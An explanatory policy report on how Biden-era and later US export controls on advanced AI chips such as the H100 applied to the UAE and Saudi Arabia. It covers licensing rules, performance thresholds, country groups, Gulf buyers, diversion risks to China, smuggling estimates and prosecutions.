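# How Biden-era AI chip controls treated the UAE and Saudi Arabia

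## How US chip licensing works and who the Gulf buyers were

In 2023 the administration of US President Joe Biden began requiring sellers to get a US government licence before shipping the most powerful AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. Both countries are long-standing security partners of the United States and had begun to put oil money into data centres. Officials reviewed the licence applications slowly. In January 2025 the administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing rule that would have capped how much computing power the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many other countries could import. The closest US allies were exempt from the caps, and countries under a US arms embargo faced refusal instead. The Trump administration dropped the caps before they were enforced but kept the licence requirement. Saudi buyers still need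 a licence, but since July 2026 the UAE government and a short list of approved companies have not needed one.

US officials largely feared that Chinese companies or the Chinese military could use chips sold to the Gulf, either through resale or over a network. How far that fear justified the controls depends on which chips the rules covered, why they covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and who was buying.

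### What the chips do

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that performs vast numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic, as does running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. The most important chip in the Gulf case is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

Developers train leading AI models on clusters of thousands of connected chips, so a buyer with slower chips can often make up the difference by buying more. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report, estimates that a chip generation stays useful for frontier training for roughly four years. It also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. A Gulf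 buyer who ordered H100s in 2023 was therefore seeking hardware that would stay useful for years.

### What triggers a licence

The legal basis for US chip licensing is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president authority over exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It also chairs the process through which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), include the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of sensitive item a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

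An exporter does not need a licence for everything. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any of these can create a licence requirement:

- **Item and destination** work as a pair. The control list gives a reason for controlling the item, and other parts of the EAR set out the countries for which that reason counts. Under the October 2023 chip rule an H100 could go to a French company in France without a licence but not to an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi.
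- **The end user** can bring in a licence requirement anywhere. If the French data centre belonged to a company with its headquarters in Beijing, the seller would need a licence after all.
- **The end use** can do the same. Work on certain missiles is an old example, and supercomputing for China a newer one.

The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has TSMC make them in Taiwan, so BIS claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software.

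Exporters can ship some controlled items without applying for a licence if they meet the conditions of a licence exception in the EAR. Otherwise they must apply, and officials review the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome that default. Case-by-case review has no default. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023), the October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for the remaining countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau. Applications to supply Emirati or Saudi companies therefore formally started with a presumption of approval, but officials could still refuse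 a licence or attach conditions to it.

### The China controls of October 2022

The Gulf measures grew out of controls on China. On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced chips bound for China, on computers containing them and on certain chip-making equipment. It also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers and some of the support Americans could give to Chinese chip production. In a rule published a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave its reasons: AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and China was seeking the chips to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. The 2022 rule supplied the control-list entry and the security argument, but left trade with other countries largely open. To narrow this gap, BIS extended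 the chip licence requirement in October 2023 to more than 40 other destinations, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS needed a number. The 2022 rule had looked at a chip's processing speed together with the speed of its connections to other chips. The 2023 rule dropped the second test and built the definition around total processing performance (TPP):

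TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less accurately, and multiplying by the bit length puts 8-bit and 16-bit performance on one scale. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. If it has several processing units, their scores are added together.

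For the H100 the sum takes two steps. Nvidia lists the SXM version, the most powerful, at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping some of the zeros in the data, and a footnote in the Nvidia datasheet puts performance without sparsity at half as much. BIS counts the figure without sparsity, which is 989.5. Nvidia's number already includes the factor of 2, so only the bit length remains:

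989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figures give the same result (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), so the SXM version of the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The rest of this report uses that figure to convert between H100s and TPP. The same calculation gives about 13,400 for the H100 NVL and 12,100 for the version that plugs into an ordinary server slot.

A chip meets the main definition, 3A090.a, if it scores 4,800 TPP or more. The H100 scores 3.3 times that threshold. A chip that scores at least 1,600 TPP also meets the definition if its "performance density", or TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. The H100 scores almost ten times the 1,600 threshold, the multiple the Institute for Progress uses. Another category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

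TPP measures arithmetic and does not account for memory, but the speed of inference usually depends on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore differ a good deal in how well they serve a finished model to users, so TPP is a better guide to what a cluster can train than to how well it can serve models.

### Country Groups and the missile list

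The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group A contains members of the international export-control regimes and other partners, and column A:5 lists the closest of these. Group B is a long list of countries that qualify for some licence exceptions. Group D lists countries of concern, with a column for each type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. Group E covers states that Washington accuses of supporting terrorism or keeps under a unilateral embargo. A country can be in several groups at once. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) listed both the UAE and Saudi Arabia in B, D:3 and D:4 in January 2024.

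The UAE and Saudi Arabia fell under the chip rule because they were listed in Country Group D:4. BIS required licences for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6, which list partner countries. Israel was in D:4 too, but it was exempt because it was also in A:6. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in neither A:5 nor A:6. They were also listed in D:3, but the chip rule did not use that group.

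The missile concern is much older than the concern about AI. On 16 June 1992 US officials published a list of 21 countries to which exporters needed a licence to send goods that they knew would help to build missiles. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Missile Components* (Holmes 1992), a report for the US government's information agency, names all 21. The list specified missile or rocket projects for seven of them, including China, India and North Korea. The other 14, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, were grouped under the heading "Middle East" with no projects specified. Joan McEntee, the Commerce official who announced the list, said that it "should not be viewed as a sanction".

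The modern D:4 column appears to descend from that list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2004) dates the Country Groups to March 1996, and its footnote lists largely the same missile projects as in 1992. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) placed both Gulf states in D:3 and D:4, and they were still there when the chip rule arrived. The grouping could change, however. Brazil, India and South Africa were all on the 1992 list, but by January 2024 none was in group D, and India had joined A:5.

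For most of this time the D:4 listing had little to do with computers. BIS described its effects in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the July 2026 rule that ended them for the UAE. For example, an exporter could not use a licence exception to show a drone controlled for missile technology reasons at an Emirati defence fair, and extra restrictions applied to goods for missiles or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. BIS used this existing list for its AI chip controls, and it happened to contain both countries. Any case for caution about their data centres therefore has to rest on other grounds.

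### Who wanted the chips

The main Emirati buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 wanted chips for its own AI work and for its cloud arm (G42 Cloud, later Core42), which sells computing power to other organisations. Its business ties to China worried US officials. The Technology Innovation Institute, a separate state body, had trained its openly available language model, Falcon, on 384 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

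In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the UAE had secured thousands of Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Abu Dhabi's thinking, quoted by OODA Loop from that report, said the country wanted to "own and control its own computational power" and not depend on the Chinese or the Americans. But the plan relied on American chips, whose export Washington could block.

The best-documented Saudi purchase was by King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). Data Center Dynamics, drawing on the same Financial Times report, said the university had ordered at least 3,000 H100s at around $40,000 each, for delivery by the end of 2023. The order comes to about $120 million, or some 47.5 million TPP if all the chips were the SXM version. KAUST already owned at least 200 A100s and was building a supercomputer, Shaheen III, with 700 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips. Fudzilla, citing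 the newspaper, reported that KAUST planned to use its chips to build its own large language model. The order was large for a university, given that Falcon was built with 384 older chips.

Three other Saudi institutions direct the kingdom's AI spending or have large computing needs themselves. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government agency in charge of national data and AI policy. The Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund, later became the owner of Humain, the AI company the kingdom launched in May 2025. Aramco is the state-controlled oil company. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia and UAE secure Nvidia GPUs in race to build AI industry* connects the 2023 purchases with the two governments' long-term plans, Vision 2030 and Vision 2031, to move their economies away from oil.

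Nearly all of these buyers were owned by the state or had close ties to it, so US officials reviewing a Gulf AI company's application often had to judge the government's intentions as well as the company's.

### Main steps, 2023 to 2026

- **August 2023:** Nvidia discloses that it now needs US licences to sell A100s and H100s to some Middle Eastern countries.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS releases the rule that extends the chip licence requirement to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other countries.
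- **17 November 2023:** The rule takes effect.
- **September 2024:** The United States designates the UAE a Major Defense Partner.
- **September 2024:** BIS opens its validated end-user programme, which approves buyers in advance, to data centres.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the diffusion rule, with caps for both countries.
- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule; the older licence requirement stays in force.
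- **May 2025:** The United States and the UAE agree on a framework for AI cooperation, and Saudi Arabia launches Humain.
- **November 2025:** The Commerce Department approves chip exports to G42 and Humain.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS issues further guidance on where it enforces the chip licence requirement.
- **10 July 2026:** BIS moves the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 and lets UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. The approval of G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
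- **August 2026:** Saudi Arabia remains in group D.

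## The 2023 licence requirement for Gulf destinations

In mid-2023 US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for some sales to the Middle East. In October BIS published a licence requirement that applied to every exporter and covered both the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### The private notice to Nvidia

Nvidia disclosed the notice on 28 August 2023, in its report for the fiscal quarter that ended on 30 July. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries* quoted Nvidia's statement that the government had informed it of an additional licence requirement for "a subset of A100 and H100 products" bound for "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". The EAR allow BIS to impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the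 matter, reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, had received a letter with similar restrictions. Gulf buyers could have tried to switch suppliers if officials had written only to Nvidia.

Nvidia did not name the countries or customers, or say which versions of the two chips the notice covered. It also gave no reason, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. A year earlier, when officials first restricted its sales to China, Nvidia had relayed their explanation that the chips might reach a military user there. Officials probably had the same worry in 2023, since they applied the same kind of restriction to the same two chips. However, the South China Morning Post reported at the time that it was unclear what risk exports to the Middle East posed.

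The phrase "certain customers" suggests that officials had particular buyers in mind as well as particular countries. They sent the notice between May and July, around the time Gulf institutions were ordering thousands of H100s. This makes the notice better evidence of a specific concern about the Gulf than the public rule that followed. But without its text, nobody outside the government and the companies could tell which buyers had caused the concern, or why.

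The notice cost Nvidia little. The company told the press that the requirement did not affect "a meaningful portion" of its revenue. Some coverage also reported that Nvidia expected no "immediate material impact" from the new curbs, but the sentence in the filing, which DigiTimes quoted, was about further restrictions "if adopted". Both statements fit the sales figures. Arab News reported quarterly sales of $13.5 billion, of which 13.9 per cent, or about $1.9 billion, came from countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan. Nvidia did not publish a figure for the Middle East, but the KAUST order of about $120 million would have made up less than 1 per cent of the quarter's sales. Demand was so strong in 2023 that Nvidia could sell elsewhere whatever it could not ship to the Gulf, so the requirement hurt the buyers more than Nvidia.

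### Which chips needed a licence

The October rule set public thresholds. For data-centre chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security used TPP and performance density to define two categories, and treated sales to the Gulf differently in each:

| Category | TPP | Performance density | Sale to the UAE or Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed |
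| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Exception available |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exception available |

BIS illustrated the 4,800 threshold with a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. Nvidia rates the older A100 at 312 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold and well below the H100. The rule also covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between chips to stay outside the 2022 controls. The rule dropped the connection-speed test, so Gulf buyers could not avoid the licence requirement by ordering these versions.

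For chips in the middle of the performance range, classification depends on density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 on 500 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6 and falls under 3A090.a. If the designer spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, the density drops to 3.75 and the chip falls under 3A090.b.

BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for the weaker category. The exception also covered gaming chips and other processors that scored 4,800 or more but were not designed or marketed for data centres. Such chips were outside 3A090 if they scored below 4,800. An exporter to China had to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment, and officials could refuse. An exporter to the UAE or Saudi Arabia did not have to give notice, but it needed a written purchase order and could not use the exception to supply a military buyer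 or project. BIS (2024) split the exception in two the following April, and the version without advance notice became Advanced Computing Authorized.

This left Gulf buyers a way to build large clusters without a licence. BIS said a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use the weaker chips to train large AI systems, and few buyers had more money than the Gulf states. However, this would have been expensive. To match the total TPP of KAUST's 3,000 H100s, a buyer would have needed about 15,800 chips with a TPP of 3,000 each, along with the power and networking to run them.

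### Where the rule applied and how officials were to review applications

The rule covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they were listed in Country Group D:4, which concerns missile technology. However, BIS classed the licence requirement as a "regional stability" control, a separate category in the EAR, and was not alleging that H100s in either country would help to build missiles.

Only part of the China package applied to the Gulf. BIS extended its controls on supercomputers and advanced chip factories from China and Macau to the rest of D:5, but not to D:4. KAUST could therefore build a supercomputer without triggering the supercomputer control, although the exporter still needed a licence for any 3A090.a data-centre chips in it.

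The rule also covered transfers within a country, so BIS could still regulate the chips after delivery. If a Saudi university wanted to give its H100s to a ministry, it would need authorisation unless the original licence already allowed the transfer. BIS defines "transfer" broadly, so even sending a machine to an outside repair company counts, though a licence exception usually covers it. Most of the EAR's other exceptions did not apply to these chips. The main ones that did were for servicing and replacement parts, some government uses and certain software.

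Licence applications for the UAE and Saudi Arabia carried a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS expected the rule changes to add about 200 licence applications a year across all affected countries. That is a small number for a requirement that reached more than 40 new destinations, and it fits a system meant to screen sales and approve most of them. In practice, officials reviewed Gulf applications slowly, which delayed buyers despite the presumption of approval.

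### The reasons BIS gave

BIS again justified the controls mainly by citing China's military ambitions. It listed uses for AI models trained on advanced chips, including uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for extending the rule to other countries. It wanted to hinder the diversion of chips to unlicensed users through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". It also cited public reports, which it considered credible, that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and had used data centres outside China that contained them. BIS said that intelligence and public comments had also informed its changes.

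The rule gave no figure for how many chips had been diverted and contained no accusation that the UAE or Saudi Arabia had engaged in either practice. Outsiders could check the general argument that a control on direct sales to China is weak if Chinese companies can buy through another country, but they could not tell from the rule how large the problem was in the Gulf.

The rule also covered only part of the activity BIS described. It required a licence to ship chips to a data centre, but not to rent computing time there to a Chinese customer, who would receive no chips. BIS acknowledged this concern and asked for public comment on what further rules cloud companies might need, including checks on their customers' identities. In the meantime, officials' opportunity to ask who would use the chips came when the hardware was shipped.

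### A missile list as a test for diversion

BIS used existing country groups to set the licence requirement, none of which measures how much a country's AI companies deal with China or how well its customs service can stop servers from being re-exported. If ties between a country's AI sector and China were the main concern, BIS could have assessed those ties country by country.

The country groups fit the rule's purpose poorly. Jordan and Oman were in D:4 with the UAE, though neither was a major buyer of AI chips. Malaysia and Singapore, which have large data-centre industries and trade extensively with China, were outside the rule's scope, so an exporter could send H100s there without a licence as long as the buyer had no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing diversion risks, according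 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The addition suggests that the 2023 rule had left out important destinations.

The choice can still reasonably be defended. A licence requirement obliges the seller to tell officials who the buyer is and wait for an answer, so a government can justify one on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. Using an existing list also spared Washington from publicly naming friendly governments as likely channels to China, and it was quick. In defending the 2022 rule, BIS argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The same reasoning applied to the Gulf, where KAUST was expecting its H100s by the end of 2023.

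BIS may have intended the rule to cover the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials had singled out Middle Eastern customers in the notice to Nvidia before they published the rule, and D:4 was an existing group made up largely of Middle Eastern countries. BIS also made an exception for partners by exempting D:4 countries that were also in A:5 or A:6. It could have added the UAE and Saudi Arabia to one of those lists in 2023 but did not.

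However, the defence works only for a light requirement. Long delays or refusals based only on a country's listing are harder to justify when a government has shown little about that country. The listing also gave Gulf governments no clear way to earn better treatment. Tighter checks on data-centre customers or on re-exports of servers might persuade officials to approve a particular licence, but the rule did not provide for removing a country from D:4 in return. Because the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in that group, the rule treated them alike, however much their dealings with China differed.

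The US licence requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia is therefore weak evidence that chips were being diverted to China through either country. Stronger evidence would come from the conduct of particular buyers, such as G42's relations with Chinese suppliers, or from cases of smuggling.

### Four sales under the rule

The rule's requirements varied by buyer. The four sales below all involve H100s shipped after the rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

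If Nvidia sells H100s to a Saudi university, it needs a licence because of the kingdom's D:4 listing. The exception for weaker chips is not available because the H100 is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. Because the university is headquartered in the kingdom, the application starts with a presumption of approval, even if the university works with Chinese laboratories or admits Chinese researchers. Officials can still ask about these ties, which were among the concerns BIS had named, and attach conditions to the licence.

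A US cloud company that wanted to put H100s in its own data centre in Abu Dhabi also needed a licence, because the 2023 rule applied by destination and had no exemption for American owners. The presumption was again approval. The company could not rely on the temporary general licence that BIS issued with the rule, because that covered work such as assembly, testing and distribution on items whose final users were outside the affected countries. The rule formally treated the company like an Emirati company with no American owner, even though US authorities have far more power over a company based in the United States. Licensing officers could decide whether to give that difference any weight.

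A shipment to the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence because the UAE is in D:4, and the application faces a presumption of denial because the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The shipment would still need a licence if the subsidiary were in Paris, because BIS had added a worldwide control on sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave a Chinese-owned cloud provider as its example.

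This part of the rule most directly matched the reasons BIS gave, but it depended on identifying the parent company correctly. An Emirati company with Chinese minority shareholders, or a Chinese company as its largest customer, would still count as Emirati and start with a presumption of approval. BIS asked for public comments on how to define a company's headquarters and whether exporters could get the information they needed to apply the definition.

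An Israeli university buying the same H100s needs no licence under the rule. Israel is in D:4, like Saudi Arabia, but it is exempt because it is also in A:6. Any other D:4 country that BIS placed in A:5 or A:6 would be exempt too. If the buyer in Israel were a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the worldwide control would apply and the seller would need a licence. Even if the Saudi and Israeli universities had identical security arrangements and plans for the chips, the rule would treat them differently because of an earlier judgement about each country's standing as a partner.

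### The requirement since 2023

The first financial effects were hard to separate from those of the China controls. Fortune (2023) reported in November that China and the other affected destinations had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia expected sales to them to fall significantly in the following quarter, but expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for it. The revenue figure combined China with the Gulf, so it does not show how much Gulf business was affected.

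The requirement outlasted the national caps that were meant to build on it. BIS went on enforcing it through 2025 and into 2026.

*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UAE became the first Arab country to receive A:5 status. Under the 2023 wording, that status would have ended the licence requirement for every buyer in the country except those with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS instead gave licence-free access only to the UAE government and approved companies. The UAE had come under the requirement because it was on a missile list, but BIS's published reasons for the change included decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's value as a trading partner, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

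Saudi Arabia received no such change. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries in the regulations themselves, so a company still needs a licence to ship H100s to a Saudi university.

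## How chips in the Gulf could serve China

Chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could help China in three ways. A buyer could ship them onward, a data centre could rent them to Chinese companies remotely, or staff and business partners could pass on trained models and the skills behind them. Friedland (2024) wrote in a Georgetown University newsletter that by October 2024 US policymakers had become increasingly concerned that some chips bound for the Middle East were destined for China. Licensing chip exports to the Gulf is a good way to prevent onward shipment, but it does much less to prevent rental or leaks of models and skills. US rules did not restrict most rental until November 2026.

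### Shipping chips onward

Chips can reach China through a company in a third country that orders them, takes delivery and sends them on to a Chinese buyer, usually through brokers. The company may be a front with no use for the chips, or a working cloud provider that passes on some of them.

Several people could notice smuggling. The seller may wonder why an unknown company wants thousands of chips, and customs officers may open a shipment. BIS also posts export control officers abroad, including in the UAE, who can visit a buyer to check that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. A July 2026 BIS notice in the Federal Register describes work with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the country's transport links.

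A destination licence suits the problem of chips being physically moved to China. Officials can refuse a licence to a company that has no data centre or no plausible use for the order, and controls on re-exports and local transfers still apply after delivery. Any breach involves moving chips, so an inspector can find it by counting them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed automating part of this check. BIS could require owners abroad to prove periodically, with software from the chip designer, that their chips are not in China.

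### Renting chips over a network

To rent computing power, a Chinese company needs only an account with a data-centre operator and a network connection. Because the chips stay where they were licensed to go, customs inspections, server counts and location checks do not reveal the rental. The operator knows who pays the bills, but may have to trace a customer's ownership to learn that the parent company is Chinese. Officials usually find out only if the operator keeps good records and shares them.

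US law generally allowed such rentals. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also said foreign customers could remotely use software on a US server without this counting as an "export", as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Some limits still applied, including sanctions lists and restrictions on particular end uses.

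After November 2023, a Chinese company that wanted H100s for its own data centre in Dubai faced a presumption of denial, but it could rent the same chips from an Emirati operator, usually without anyone needing to apply for a licence. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies' sites abroad when it revised its licensing policy in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), so this difference remained.

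Officials could influence rentals only indirectly through a hardware licence. They decide on the licence once, before shipment, but a cloud company can take on new customers at any time while the chips are still useful. Licence conditions can limit whom the operator serves, but then someone has to monitor compliance. If officials kept Chinese customers out of a data centre in Abu Dhabi, those customers could lawfully rent in Malaysia or Singapore, which the 2023 rule did not cover.

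Congress began to respond before BIS changed its position. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026.

### Passing on models and know-how

Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips to run it can use the model without paying for the training. For weights to reach China from a Gulf data centre, someone with access has to copy them, or a business partner who received them legitimately has to share them. The developer's security staff are most likely to notice, but they may not, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Know-how is even harder to track, because engineers take it with them when they change jobs or work on joint projects.

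The January 2025 diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, included a control intended to address this problem. It required licences for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It did not cover openly published models such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon, which Chinese developers could download anyway. BIS never enforced the rule and removed the weights control in November 2026.

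Chip licences limit leaks of model weights only indirectly. With fewer chips, a Gulf laboratory will train fewer models worth copying, and officials can ask about its staff and partners when it applies for a licence. But if an American developer runs its best model in a Gulf data centre, the protection of the weights depends more on security inside the building than on the number of chips there.

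### Estimates of smuggling to China

Public estimates cover only physical smuggling. The earliest, by CNAS (2023), appeared a week after BIS released the rule that covered the Gulf. The most detailed is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so one newer, faster chip can count as more than one H100.

| Estimate | Period covered | Central figure | Range |
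|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Plausibly low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

If the 2023 figure was about right, BIS acted before smuggling had become a large business. CNAS thought at the time that independent entrepreneurs did most of it, and expected more organised networks to follow as AI became more valuable to the Chinese state. BIS therefore had reason to issue the October 2023 rule as a precaution, but could not have based it on a record of mass diversion.

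CNAS estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 using a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each unknown quantity. It modelled smuggling through two channels, shell companies that resell fairly small batches and real cloud providers that buy in bulk and re-export a portion. The second channel is more relevant to the Gulf, where the big buyers included cloud companies. CNAS took its inputs from press investigations by six outlets. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its median estimate was that smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

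Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. It first added up allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Its second method multiplied the number of vendors in China by the likely sales of each and gave about 700,000. The median of the combined estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

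These figures are less reliable than their agreement suggests. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI took parts of its vendor model from CNAS. The other half of Epoch AI's calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its central assumption was about 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The public allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90 per cent of which come from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed.

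Even so, large-scale smuggling is hard to doubt, because much of the evidence comes from sellers inside China as well as investigators outside it. The 3,000 H100s that KAUST ordered in 2023 equal less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate. Diverting the whole order would have helped one Chinese laboratory a good deal but barely changed the national total.

### Prosecutions

Court cases reveal more about smuggling routes than about the total number of chips smuggled. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals and two US citizens with using a fake property business in Tampa, Florida, to smuggle chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) described shipments through Malaysia, and Fortune (2026) also reported shipments through Thailand. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s went to China between October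 2024 and January 2025. They also alleged that law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 newer H200 chips.

The case against a company called ALX Solutions shows how an on-site check can work. One of its 2023 invoices, for more than $28.4 million, allegedly named a customer in Singapore. US export control officers found no such company at the address, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*. Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s in this case.

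The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. They say that Supermicro employees directed servers to a company that lacked the capacity to use them, and that brokers then sent most of them to China. Epoch AI points out that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China, in April and May 2025. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list of cases have yet to be proved in court.

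### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors across Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, mostly of a recent generation, as possibly diverted. Its model also allows for none of them having reached China, because the inventory gap does not show where they went.

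In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described an open investigation, which is unusual. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the timeline. Commerce began looking into possible diversion in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an on-site check in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

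No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police had found no offence but had warned a former Megaspeed executive and barred her from re-entering the country, and that investigations were continuing. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether anyone halted its inquiry. The joint statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

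Megaspeed bought and operated in Singapore and Malaysia, where it had data centres. Chip exports to these countries did not need a destination licence at the time. If the 2023 rule had covered them, officials would have had to review the company's purchases before delivery and could have asked who owned it and who its customers were. A Saudi university ordering a small fraction as many chips had to go through this review. The case therefore strengthens the argument for licensing large data-centre sales but weakens the argument for the list of countries that BIS used.

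### Why the lack of Gulf cases is hard to read

None of the cases above has a publicly known link to a company in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The transit points in those cases are in South-East Asia. Epoch AI lists 12 alleged sources of diverted chips and names no Gulf buyer. But it does not give every route, so some of the chips may have passed through a Gulf port.

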